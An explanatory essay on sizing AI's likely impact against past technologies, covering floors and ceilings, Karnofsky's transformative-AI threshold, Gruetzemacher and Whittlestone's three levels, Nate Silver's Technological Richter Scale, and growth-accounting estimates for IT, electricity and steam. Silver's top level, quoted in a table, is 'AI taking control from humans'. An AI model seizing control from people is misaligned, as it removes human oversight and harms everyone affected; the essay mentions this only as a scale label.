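# How to bound the impact of AI by comparing it with the internet, the Industrial Revolution and larger changes

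## What it means to size AI against past technologies

Forecasts of the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) range from a useful addition to office software to a change as deep as the invention of farming. Forecasters often name a technology or historical upheaval whose effects are already known and place AI above or below it. Economists, investors, the heads of AI companies and their critics all argue this way.

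Comparisons made in 2025 and 2026 differ widely. Benedict Evans, an independent technology analyst, holds that AI is as big a deal as the internet or mobile phones but no bigger, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *A rational conversation on where AI is actually going*. Mary Daly, who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compared AI's development with that of electricity in her February 2026 speech *The AI Moment?*. *AI 2027*, a scenario of the near future published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and their co-authors, predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had.

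### Floors, ceilings and central guesses

Comparisons of AI with the internet, electricity and the Industrial Revolution are different kinds of claim. A *floor* is the smallest impact that someone considers plausible for AI by a stated date, and a *ceiling* is the largest. The person's central guess is somewhere between them.

Evans's phrase "as big as" sets a lower bound on AI's impact, and his word "only" sets an upper bound at the same level, so his claim leaves no range. *AI 2027* opens with a lower bound but no upper one, since it describes an impact "exceeding" that of the Industrial Revolution. This bound also depends on someone building *superhuman* AI, so a reader who doubts that will happen within the decade can accept the sentence and still expect very little change.

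The electricity comparison is usually a central guess, though people use it to estimate different things. Daly used it mainly for the pace of change. Nearly a hundred years passed between Michael Faraday's work on electric current around 1830 and the gains in American productivity, and she said that nobody is sure whether today's generative AI is enough to reorganise production. The economist Joseph Davis, in an article on interest.co.nz, uses electricity to show how hard it is to foresee new uses, since few people imagined electric streetcars or household appliances before electric power became economically viable. He compares the size of AI's effect with that of the personal computer instead, and thinks it may take another year or two to find out whether AI will match it.

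Each of these claims needs a date, a region and a measure before it can turn out true or false. "No bigger than the internet" might mean that by 2035 AI will have added no more to American output per hour than computers and the internet did. It might also mean that by 2075 AI will have changed the daily life of most people on earth no more than the internet did. Either statement could be true without the other. The region matters because new technologies spread unevenly. If AI raises output by 10% in countries that produce half of the world's output, and does nothing elsewhere, world output rises by 5%. The measure matters because economic gains don't always reach workers. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) recounts the historian Robert Allen's finding that output per worker rose in the early Industrial Revolution while real wages stagnated. An observer in Manchester in 1840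 could have called the change enormous based on output per worker, or worthless based on real wages.

The measure also needs a baseline. Output in 2040 will differ from output today for many reasons, and AI's impact is only the gap between what happens and what would have happened without AI.

A claim can include numbers and still be vague. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, says AI will have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, over a decade instead of a century. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) introduced, he added that this was probably an underestimate, which makes it more like a lower bound than a central guess. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the Industrial Revolution had doubled output per person in a century. Ten times that 100% gain is a gain of 1,000%, which would require output per person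 to grow by about 27% a year for ten years. But ten times the impact could also mean ten doublings, in which case output per person would double every year and end up 1,024 times as high. Hassabis may have meant neither, since he was talking about curing disease as much as about output, and he also said there that economists who ask where AI shows up in GDP astound him.

### Why people reach for the past

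Nobody has a direct forecast of AI's effects that others have reason to trust. The systems that matter most to the argument are new or do not exist yet, so there is no series of earlier cases to calculate from. Historians can measure past changes using evidence such as output, wages, and the dates when factories and households adopted a new machine. A *reference point* is a past or imagined change of roughly known size to which AI can be compared. A *reference scale* is a set of reference points ordered from small to large.

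People rank these technologies differently. In earlier remarks carried by the Press and Journal, Hassabis said human-level AI would have at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, and suggested that its effect might be larger and closer to that of electricity or fire. That order puts electricity above the Industrial Revolution, but Kishtainy counts three industrial revolutions, which began with steam, electricity, and information and communication technology. On his count, the internet is part of an industrial revolution, so someone who calls AI "another Industrial Revolution" may mean nothing larger than someone who calls it internet-sized. According to the blurb for Farnam Street's podcast interview *Benedict Evans*, Evans denies that AI is the new electricity and calls it the biggest change since the iPhone.

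Adjectives are no better at conveying the size of AI's impact. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, a study for policymakers, found that people use "transformative" for anything from a modest reorganisation of industries to a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The AI analyst Holden Karnofsky used the word in the larger sense.

Different measures of impact can also call for different reference points. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI with nuclear weapons for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effect on work, and with personal computers and mobile phones for the way it reaches users. The essay contains no measurements, so it can't establish how large AI's impact will be in any of these respects, but it is still a good reason not to rely on one comparison for every measure. A technology could add little to output and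 much to the risk of catastrophe, as nuclear weapons did.

Comparing AI with a past technology estimates only the size of its impact. Someone who expects AI to have as large an impact as the internet doesn't have to expect that impact to take as long or benefit the same people.

### Bounding an outcome and predicting it

Suppose one economist predicts that AI will raise output per person in rich countries by 15% by 2040, compared with a world without AI. That single number will almost surely not be exactly right. A colleague instead gives a range of 3% to 60%, and puts the chance of a result outside it at one in ten. She has bounded the outcome, though she may have no firm view on where in the range it will fall.

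Bounds and predictions need different arguments. To defend her ceiling, the colleague needs a reason why nothing larger can happen in time, for instance that people will still have to do some essential task and this will slow down everything else. The ceiling fails if even one credible route to a larger effect, however unlikely, has a higher probability than the error she allowed herself. To defend her floor, she needs an argument about gains that would arrive even if progress in AI stopped tomorrow. The economist who predicts 15% has to weigh all the possible routes against each other.

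This makes bounding more modest than forecasting, and sensible where the technology is hard to foresee. Evans (2025), in *AI Eats the World*, observed that people knew the physical limits of what could happen in the following year with personal computers, the web and smartphones, but do not know them with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity. They expect AI's effects to arrive slowly even if the technology advances fast, which bounds the speed of change, but they decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045.

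Bounds can fail by being too wide as well as too narrow. A forecast that AI's impact will fall somewhere between nothing and the end of civilisation is sure to be right, but it doesn't help a government decide what to prepare for.

### The economics that the comparisons need

*Output per person* is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, divided by its population. If output grows by 3% and the population by 1%, output per person grows by about 2%. Economists use it as a rough measure of material living standards, but as an average it doesn't show who received the gain.

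*Total factor productivity* is output per combined unit of labour and capital, where capital means buildings, machines, software and the like. Economists calculate its growth as a remainder, the part of growth that more work and more equipment do not explain. With the usual round weights of one third for capital and two thirds for labour, the sum is:

TFP growth = output growth − (⅓ × capital growth) − (⅔ × labour growth)

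In an economy where output and capital each grow by 3% a year and hours worked by 0.6%, total factor productivity grows by 3 − 1 − 0.4 = 1.6%, with capital weighted by one third and hours by two thirds. If companies then build data centres fast enough to raise capital growth to 4.5% and output growth to 3.5%, total factor productivity still grows by 3.5 − 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.6%. Two people could therefore disagree about AI's impact during the same investment boom simply because one looks at output growth and the other at total factor productivity growth.

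*Compound growth* is growth on top of earlier growth. An economy that grows at an annual rate *g* for *t* years becomes (1 + *g*)^*t* times as large. Dividing 70 by the percentage rate gives a good estimate of the *doubling time*, which is about 70 years at 1% and 35 years at 2%. The estimate is less accurate at high rates: at 30% it gives 2.3 years, but the true figure is 2.6.

The distinction between a *level effect* and a *growth effect* matters so much because growth compounds. A level effect is a one-off rise in output, after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. The table follows an economy that starts at 100 and would grow by 2% a year without AI. In one case, AI adds 10% to output, spread evenly over the first ten years, and then nothing more. In the other, AI raises annual growth by one percentage point, to 3%, for 50 years.

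| Year | Without AI | One-off gain of 10% | One extra point of growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 134 |
| 25 | 164 | 180 | 209 |
| 50 | 269 | 296 | 438 |

After 50 years, the growth effect has left the economy 63% larger than it would have been without AI, compared with 10% for the level effect. After ten years the two are practically the same, so an economist with only the first decade of data could not tell them apart from output alone. For the same reason, a few good years of productivity figures do not prove that a new era has begun.

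A *general-purpose technology* improves for a long time, is useful in most sectors, and prompts further inventions. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples. Kishtainy adds that such a technology often brings a new method of invention, and he thinks AI is probably both. The effect on the whole economy depends on how widely the technology is used. Raising productivity by 20% in a sector that makes up 5% of the economy raises overall productivity by about 1%, while the same improvement across 80% of the economy raises it by 16%. Kishtainy reports the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that the gains from steam came only after 1830, because the industries that adopted it early were such a small part of the British economy. Calling AI a general-purpose technology doesn't tell us how large its effect will be, since the effects of steam, electricity and computers differed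 in both size and timing.

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into actual use, including the reorganisation of work that it requires. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates it from invention (such as a large language model) and innovation (such as a code editor built on that model). Within diffusion, he distinguishes early adoption, when individuals start to make simple apps with AI, from the later adaptation of habits and products. Access alone is a poor guide to diffusion. *AI as Normal Technology* reports that in 2025, almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

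In the San Francisco Fed speech, Daly gave the example of banks that use AI to check the documents in loan applications. This saves them time and money, but they leave the rest of the process unchanged. She likened this to a factory owner who replaces a steam engine with an electric motor but doesn't reorganize the factory floor.

Diffusion also explains how views that seem opposed can be compatible. Suppose AI raises output by 20% in every firm that reorganises around it, and that firms producing a tenth of the economy's output have reorganised by 2031 and firms producing half by 2046. Total output would then be 2% higher in 2031 and 10% higher in 2046 because of AI. A sceptic who predicts a gain of at most 3% by 2031 and an enthusiast who predicts at least 8% by 2046 would both be right.

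### The steps of the task

Sizing AI against the past, or checking somebody else's attempt, takes the following steps.

1. Choose a reference scale and fix what separates each level from the next, so that two people who put AI at the same level mean the same thing.
2. Measure what the internet, electricity and steam did to productivity, and how long each took.
3. Measure the Industrial Revolution separately, since the claim about it concerns the growth rate of the world as well as the level of output.
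4. Add imagined reference points for the changes that history does not supply.
5. Work out what AI would have to be able to do at each level, and how widely people would have to use it.
6. Test the arguments for a low ceiling and the arguments for a high floor.
7. Read the evidence of 2025 and 2026 with the delays of diffusion in mind.
8. Put a probability on each level for a stated date, and then ask how much of the result the comparisons can really support.

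## Choosing a scale and fixing its levels

A forecaster can rank AI against past technologies using a published scale. Holden Karnofsky's has a single threshold, Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone's has three levels, and Nate Silver's has ten. These authors disagree about what makes an impact large, so a forecaster can change AI's ranking just by switching scales.

### A single threshold

In 2016 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. To explain its interest, Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked which developments had mattered most in history and whether AI could match them. He thought it might, though he expected that most causes could not. He roughly defined *transformative AI* as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or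 more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

Karnofsky admitted that this leaves a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. Under it, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- It could do everything that human scientists have to do to develop some other technology, without their help, and people later widely credit that technology as the main driver of such a transition.
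- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance as a very advanced form of surveillance or autonomous weapon.

Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, though neither strictly implies the other. The description about jobs and wages concerns what AI is able to do, while the rough definition concerns its effect on the world. If a laboratory built a system that could do most of the world's jobs and regulators kept it off the market, the system would fit the description but output would hardly change. A forecast of "transformative AI by 2036" could therefore refer to the invention of such a system or to the upheaval it causes, and these might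 be decades apart.

Karnofsky meant his threshold to be easier to reach than artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can. An AI that read scientific papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technological progress enough to qualify, even if it could do little else.

Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser wrote a short note, *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* (2019), to clarify how high the threshold was. He said most people who came across the definition misunderstood it unless they already knew the organisation's work. He suspected that talk of a "4th industrial revolution" was partly to blame, because people who use that phrase usually mean a much smaller change. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment over recorded history to show that the first Industrial Revolution changed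 them far more than the Black Death, the world wars or the second and third industrial revolutions did.

The meaning of "transformative AI" has shifted even inside Open Philanthropy, which introduced the term. Karnofsky deliberately included systems that lack many human abilities, but in a 2024 post, Open Philanthropy staff described transformative AI as systems that could match or surpass human intelligence. A year later the funder renamed its whole AI programme "Navigating Transformative AI" (*AI Program Update*, 2025). Since the term is still used, it helps to check which meaning a writer intends.

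### Three levels of transformation

Karnofsky's threshold puts everything smaller than the Industrial Revolution into one class, so it can't separate an AI as important as electricity from one that hardly matters. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) offered a finer division. They had compared four definitions of transformative AI, including Karnofsky's, and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. One covered AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", without specifying how large a change must be to count as radical.

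They built their levels from three properties. A change is *practically irreversible* if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it once it has happened. Getting rid of electricity today would probably kill a great many people, because healthcare and international trade depend on it. *Breadth* is how many aspects of life and society the change affects. *Extremity* is how large the change is for its time. All their levels require practically irreversible change:

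- *Narrowly transformative AI* could change one domain or sector, such as warfare or education. The historical example is the effect of nuclear weapons on warfare.
- *Transformative AI* could change most important aspects of life and society. Electricity and the internal combustion engine are the examples, and a rise in productivity throughout the economy is a key sign.
- *Radically transformative AI* is just as broad, and could also radically change the measures of human progress and well-being, or reverse trends that people had thought irreversible. It corresponds to the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

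What Karnofsky calls transformative is therefore *radically* transformative here, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's plain "transformative AI" is too small for his threshold.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone deliberately used the word "could" in these definitions because they wanted to classify systems before anyone knows their effects, and they matched particular advances in AI to each level. A surveillance system that could permanently end political dissent therefore counts as narrowly transformative even if no government ever adopts it. A floor or a ceiling, by contrast, concerns what will actually happen by some date. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also warn that AI might skip levels, bringing radical change without any smaller transformation first.

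The lowest level also has no minimum size. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, as an example of *lock-in*, in which a technology becomes so widely used that switching is extremely difficult. They treat lock-in as closely related to irreversibility. A file format for AI models that every office adopted and none could easily drop might then qualify for the same level as nuclear weapons. Elsewhere they describe an extreme impact on a narrow but important part of life, and anyone who uses the level should add that condition to the definition.

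### The Technological Richter Scale

Nate Silver, a statistician best known for forecasting elections, introduced the *Technological Richter Scale* in his book *On the Edge* to rank inventions of every size. In *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the levels in full and disputes some of Silver's placements.

| Level | What belongs there | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
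| 1 | A half-formed thought | An idea in the shower |
| 2 | An idea that someone uses but never spreads | A family's better way to brine a chicken |
| 3 | An idea that enters the official record | A patent or prototype |
| 4 | An invention that somebody pays for | A product on sale, or a design that a company buys |
| 5 | A commercial success that matters in its category | Cool Ranch Doritos, the leading brand of windscreen wipers |
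| 6 | A contender for technology of the year, with some effects outside its field | Post-it notes (6.0), the video recorder (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | A leading invention of the decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, with disruptive effects throughout society | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
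| 10 | The start of a new epoch for humanity and the planet | AI taking control from humans |

Silver borrowed two features from Charles Richter's scale for earthquakes. Inventions at each level are ten times as powerful as those one level below, and about a tenth as common.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, finds the scale highly useful but disputes several rankings. Silver put the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. When Mowshowitz polled his readers on the blockchain against various 6s, it lost so heavily that he moved it down to "at best a low 6". Microwaves then lost to the real 7s. Electricity easily beat the internet and cars in the polls, although Silver puts all three at the same level. Mowshowitz also thinks Silver underrates credit cards, at least if debit cards count too, and that squeezing the lower levels together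 to make room at the top might be better.

These polls are weak evidence of impact, since the voters were Mowshowitz's followers who chose to answer. His supporting calculation isn't much stronger. He cites an estimate by the chatbot Claude that microwaves have saved people time worth $4.5 trillion, and compares it with a market value of about $2 trillion for all cryptocurrency. The first figure is savings accumulated over decades, while the second is the current price of something whose owners hope it will be useful later. The polls suggest that people can often agree on which of two inventions mattered more without agreeing on how much more.

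Mowshowitz also used the scale to set a floor for AI's impact. Writing when GPT-4 and its rivals were the best models available, he considered an 8.0 certain even without major improvements, and about 8.5 with the improvements he was confident would come. He calls this the world where AI is "only internet big". Only 45% of the readers who answered his poll agreed that models one generation better would eventually be at least that important. Although level 9 has several historical examples, he finds it hard to imagine AI stopping there, because he expects an AI that powerful to help build one that reaches 10.

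### Nuclear weapons, electricity and the Industrial Revolution

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put nuclear weapons in their lowest class and electricity in their middle one. Silver ranks nuclear weapons (9) above electricity (8).

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone have no class for a technology that is narrow but extreme. They assume, for practical reasons, that breadth and extremity rise together, so extremity only counts once a technology is broad. Nuclear weapons would stay in the lowest class however much they changed war. Silver doesn't test for breadth. He concedes that nuclear weapons may have no obvious effect on daily life in a country under a superpower's protection, but he puts them at 9 because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity. He calls this thinking in expected-value terms, which means weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

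However, Silver seems to rank fire and the printing press by what they did, and mixing the two methods causes confusion when people apply the scale to AI. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of reaching level 10 and otherwise ends up at level 8, and each level is ten times as large as the last. If a level-8 impact counts as 1, the expected impact is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, slightly above level 9. Someone who hears that "AI is a 9" can't tell whether the speaker expects an impact like the printing press's, or one like the internet's with a small chance of something much larger. It is better to use each level to describe an outcome and state its probability separately.

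Other rankings don't settle the order. A panel of experts ranked nuclear fission 21st in The Atlantic's *The 50 Greatest Breakthroughs Since the Wheel*, while electricity came second, behind the printing press, as Electronic Design reported. This supports Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, but the panel was judging nuclear power stations as well as bombs, and one panelist ordered his choices by date of invention, not importance. A commenter on *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* asked whether nuclear weapons had changed the course of any conflict in the past quarter century. If they haven't, the case for rating them a 9 depends even more on the danger of a future war.

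This disagreement matters for AI because some of the effects people fear are narrow. If AI made biological weapons much easier to build and did little else, it would fall in the lowest class under Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definitions but could rate a 9 under Silver's reasoning about nuclear weapons.

The Industrial Revolution is hard to place because it involved many inventions. Scientific American's *Not So Revolutionary* lists the steam engine, steamboat, locomotive, telegraph, cotton gin and steel plow among those of the period. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone name no single technology as a precedent for their highest level, since scholars disagree about how much credit the steam engine deserves. This disagreement is a problem for Karnofsky's detailed definition, because two of its descriptions depend on identifying the main driver of a transition. Historians may disagree about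 AI's role for a long time too. Karnofsky's test based on jobs and wages doesn't require identifying a main driver.

The levels that Mowshowitz quotes from Silver don't include the Industrial Revolution. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* puts it below 10, along with agriculture and the atomic bomb. If each of the six Industrial Revolution inventions on Scientific American's list had as much impact as the internet, at level 8, their total would be only about 8.8 on a scale where each level is ten times the one below. That is lower than the printing press. Either some of the inventions had much more impact than the internet, or the combination had more impact than the sum of its parts. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's account suggests the second explanation, since they describe the Industrial Revolution as the start of self-sustaining growth.

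AI has the same problem. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that it is arguably a method that leads to a cluster of technologies, such as language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. Someone who counts only chatbots will place AI lower on the scale than someone who also counts robots and the medicines that AI helps to discover. Forecasters need to decide which technologies to count before they choose a level.

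Agriculture is another borderline case. Silver reserves level 10 for technologies that begin a new epoch, and he dates the present epoch, the Holocene, to roughly 12,000 years ago, when humans began to alter the shape of the earth with their technologies. Farming was surely one of the most important of these, so it has a good claim to level 10 by his own definition. Moving it there would give the level a historical precedent, and AI could then reach it without taking control from anyone.

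People who rank inventions can also overlook when the impact arrived. The historian David Edgerton (2008) objects that timelines of technology use the dates of invention and innovation, such as 1903 for flight and 1965 for the internet. An invention's level can change long after those dates. Electricity, for example, was not an 8 in 1850. Mowshowitz accepted that AI had not yet had as much impact as the inventions at level 7, even though he called an 8 inevitable. A claim that AI is an 8 therefore needs a date, for the same reason that a floor or ceiling does.

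### What "ten times" could mean

According to the US Geological Survey's *Earthquake Magnitude, Energy Release, and Shaking Intensity*, each step in magnitude means a tenfold increase in the amplitude of the waves on a seismogram but about 32 times as much energy. Silver writes that Richter's scale measures the energy of earthquakes and that a magnitude 7 is ten times as powerful as a magnitude 6, but the factor of ten applies to amplitude, not energy. Silver's definition for inventions doesn't name a quantity to measure.

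We can try fixing the levels in dollars. If world output is about $100 trillion a year and a level-8 invention adds 10% to it, that invention is worth $10 trillion a year. Each level down is worth a tenth as much, so a level-7 invention is worth $1 trillion a year and a level-6 invention $100 billion. But the lowest levels then get implausibly high values: a chicken recipe that only one family knows, at level 2, would be worth $10 million a year, and a stray thought in the shower, at level 1, would be worth $1 million.

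Starting from the bottom doesn't work either. If the recipe is worth $100 a year to the family, electricity, six levels higher, would be worth only $100 million. To get from $100 to $10 trillion in six equal steps, each level would have to be about 68 times as large as the one before.

The tenfold rule is more believable at the top of the scale, the part that matters for AI. For levels 7 to 10, the same assumption gives output gains of 1%, 10%, 100% and 1,000%. But if output is the unit, nuclear weapons fall far below level 9. Any other unit would probably misplace some other invention, because Silver's examples are important for different reasons.

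His claim about rarity fits his descriptions better. A 6 is a contender for technology of the year, a 7 for the decade and an 8 for the century. If the pattern continues, a 9 would come about once in a thousand years and a 10 about once in ten thousand. Silver also says that people can count the 9s on one or two hands. If there have been ten of them, there should be about a hundred 8s and a thousand 7s, and a historian could try to check those counts. But rarity depends on how fast people invent things, and Silver's 8s all reached wide use within the last 150 years. A once-in-a-century invention may be smaller in a period of rapid invention than in a slow one.

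Without the tenfold rule, the scale is closer to the Mercalli scale, which has no mathematical basis and ranks earthquakes only by what people observe. *The Modified Mercalli Intensity Scale*, also from the US Geological Survey, describes levels that run from shaking nobody notices, through waking people and damaging chimneys, to total destruction. An earthquake has many intensities because the shaking differs from place to place, and a technology's impact can vary in the same way. One reader of Mowshowitz's post pointed out that printing existed in Asia for a thousand years with minimal cultural impact, so even a technology rated 9 may merit that rating only in some regions.

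A scale that ranks its levels without measuring the distances between them is still useful. A forecaster can say that AI will reach at least level 8 and at most level 9. She can also give the probability that AI will reach each level. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for these probabilities. On such a scale, Mowshowitz's 8.5 means only that AI would rank above an ordinary level-8 invention and below everything at level 9.

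A forecaster can't take averages of levels that are only ranked. Suppose one person is certain that AI will reach exactly level 9, and another thinks that levels 8 and 10 are equally likely. Both forecasts have an average level of 9. If each level were ten times the last, the second person's expected impact would be about five times the first's, since counting level 8 as 1 makes level 9 worth 10 and the average of levels 8 and 10 worth 50.5. If the levels are only ranked, we can't tell whose expected impact is larger. But we can still compare the chance each person gives to a level-10 outcome, which is zero for the first and 50% for the second.

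Another reader suggested ranking technologies with *Elo ratings*, the system used in chess to turn game results into scores. People would vote on pairs of inventions, much as they did in Mowshowitz's polls. Distances between ratings would have a meaning, since a 400-point gap predicts that the higher-rated invention will win about ten votes out of eleven. But those distances would measure how reliably voters prefer one invention to another. If everyone agreed that the microwave was slightly more important than the Post-it note, the gap in ratings would be enormous, though the gap in impact could be tiny.

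### Which scale to use

| Scale | Levels | Main test | Nuclear weapons | Electricity | Industrial Revolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | One threshold | Comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions | Below | Below | At the threshold |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | Three | Irreversibility, breadth and extremity | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
| Silver | Ten | Judgement of the effect on society | 9 | 8 | Below 10, according to Second Thoughts |

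Karnofsky's threshold suits a government or funder deciding whether to prepare for an extreme change. It doesn't help settle a dispute between someone who expects AI to have as much impact as the internet and someone who expects it to have as much as electricity, because both predict that AI will stay below the threshold. Anyone who puts a date on the threshold should say whether the date is for AI capable of causing the transition or for the transition itself.

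Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels are better for questions about where AI's effects will fall. For example, a defence ministry might care a lot about a permanent change in warfare, even if it never shows up in national output. But the levels are poor for comparing dangers, because a narrow technology can't rise above the lowest level, however deadly it is.

Silver's scale is the most convenient for stating a floor and a ceiling, or for collecting forecasts from many people, because it has several levels in the range where forecasters disagree. They should treat it as a ranking and ignore the tenfold rule. None of these scales is precise enough for claims about productivity or wages, so it is better to compare AI directly with measured figures for an earlier technology.

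Whichever scale a forecaster picks, a number alone isn't enough. "AI will be an 8" could become "by 2040, AI, including robots that run on it, will have changed work and daily life in rich countries about as much as the internet had by 2020, and less than the printing press eventually did". The longer version is clumsy, but it ensures that people who disagree about the forecast are disagreeing about the same claim.

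## Measuring the internet, electricity and steam

Economists have used the same method, *growth accounting*, to work out what computers, electricity and steam each added to productivity. Anyone who compares AI with one of these technologies can use the results to say how large an effect they expect and how long it might take.

### How growth accounting works

Growth accounting usually starts from *labour productivity*, or output per hour worked. It divides growth in labour productivity among additional equipment, a better educated or more experienced workforce, and total factor productivity.

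Information technology (IT), which here means computer hardware, software and communications equipment, contributes in two ways. Firms throughout the economy use it, and the industries that make it become more efficient. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, added the two together:

IT contribution = (IT's share of income × growth of IT capital per hour worked) + (relative size of the IT-making industries × their total factor productivity growth)

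The calculation has four steps.

1. Find the share of all income that goes to the owners of IT capital. In a competitive economy, this share also shows how much IT matters to output. If IT earns 5% of income, 10% more IT capital should raise output by about 0.5%.
2. Multiply the share by the growth of IT capital per hour worked. Economists call the result the contribution of *capital deepening*.
3. Estimate total factor productivity growth in the industries that make IT. Byrne and colleagues inferred it from prices: if computers get cheaper much faster than the labour and parts that go into them, their makers must have become more efficient.
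4. Multiply that growth by the size of those industries relative to the economy, and add the result to the capital deepening.

Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, used Oliner and Sichel's estimates to show how much information and communications technology contributed to US economic growth in 1996–2000. Computer hardware earned 1.8% of income and its stock grew by 35.9% a year, so it contributed 0.018 × 35.9 = 0.65 percentage points to annual growth. Software added about 0.55 points, communications equipment 0.16, and efficiency gains among computer and chip makers 0.50, for a total of 1.86 points a year. These are contributions to growth in total output, so Crafts did not subtract the growth in hours worked.

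This method misses *spillovers*, which are benefits to firms that did not pay for them. If a retailer uses computers to redesign its deliveries and its rivals copy the design, the method counts the rivals' gains as total factor productivity growth in retail, not as a contribution from IT.

### Computers and the internet

Byrne and colleagues applied the method to American businesses outside farming. The figures are percentage points a year.

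| | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |
| Contribution from using IT | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Contribution from making IT | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Total contribution of IT | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.64 |

Labour productivity grew almost twice as fast between 1995 and 2004 as in the previous two decades, then growth returned to its old rate. IT's contribution to growth rose by 0.73 percentage points during the boom, about half of the 1.5-point acceleration. Most of the other half came from faster total factor productivity growth in industries that do not make IT, which could be a spillover from computers or have little to do with them.

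In *Explaining a Productive Decade*, Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007) looked for the cause of the productivity boom by comparing the years before and after 2000. Until 2000, IT accounted for all of the acceleration. Companies then cut their IT investment, and IT's contribution fell from 1.84 to 1.12 percentage points a year, yet productivity grew even faster. If this later growth was a delayed benefit of computers bought in the 1990s, it should have been strongest in the industries that had bought the most. Oliner and colleagues found a link between industries' IT use and their productivity growth in the 1990s, but not after 2000. They also found that the industries whose profits had fallen most tended to make the largest productivity gains, which suggests that cost-cutting played a part.

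But the official figures left out most of what companies spent on *intangible capital*, such as new ways of organising work. When Oliner and colleagues added estimates of it, productivity growth looked faster in the late 1990s and slower after 2000. Spillovers from IT may therefore have helped throughout the decade. It seems reasonable to credit IT with at least half of the acceleration, but unsafe to credit it with all of it.

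Estimates for later years differ even more. The think tank ITIF (2016) reported that Byrne and Carol Corrado found that IT contributed 1.4 points a year in 2004–14, more than twice the 0.64 in the table. If they are right, IT kept contributing nearly as much as it had during the boom, and the slowdown had other causes. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) credit software and software research with half of the 2% annual growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2024, or 1 point a year. They interpret this as partly an effect of AI. Because AI is software, its contribution will be hard to separate from that of other computing.

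None of these estimates isolates the internet. In an interview with Krugman (2025), *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who has studied IT since the 1980s, said he thinks the internet contributed to the boom, but that the large software systems companies used to manage supplies and customers contributed more. Krugman pointed out that broadband and the iPhone spread around the time the boom ended. "Internet-sized" is therefore shorthand for the effect of computers and the internet together.

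Baily, Kane and colleagues (2025) say that, among leading economies whose productivity growth has slowed since the early 1970s, only the United States had a surge in 1995–2004. They attribute it mainly to the country's role in the global IT sector. Nearly half of IT's contribution during the surge came from making IT, and a country that imported all its computers would have missed that part of the gain.

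### Electricity and steam

Crafts estimated that electricity added 0.56 percentage points a year to American growth between 1899 and 1929, and 0.98 points a year in the 1920s alone. About 0.3 of those 0.98 points came from electrical equipment and power companies. The other 0.7 came from factories that became more productive by giving each machine its own electric motor. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 5.3% a year in the 1920s, up from 0.5% in the two decades before, and the economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright had attributed 2.4 points of this to the motors. Manufacturing made up about 30% of the economy, so those 2.4 points added about 0.7 points to overall growth.

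The estimate for the 1920s therefore rests largely on one statistical comparison between industries. The estimate for 1899–1929 is probably also too high, because Crafts had to use electricity's share of the capital stock in 1925 for the whole period. But he left out any effect electricity had on office productivity, which nobody had seriously studied.

Steam added less to productivity growth and took longer to do so. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated that steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth in 1760–1800 and 0.02 in 1800–30. Its contribution rose to 0.20 points in 1830–50, as the railways spread, and to 0.38 in 1850–70, before falling to 0.21 in 1870–1910. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, dated the peak to about a hundred years after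 Watt's invention.

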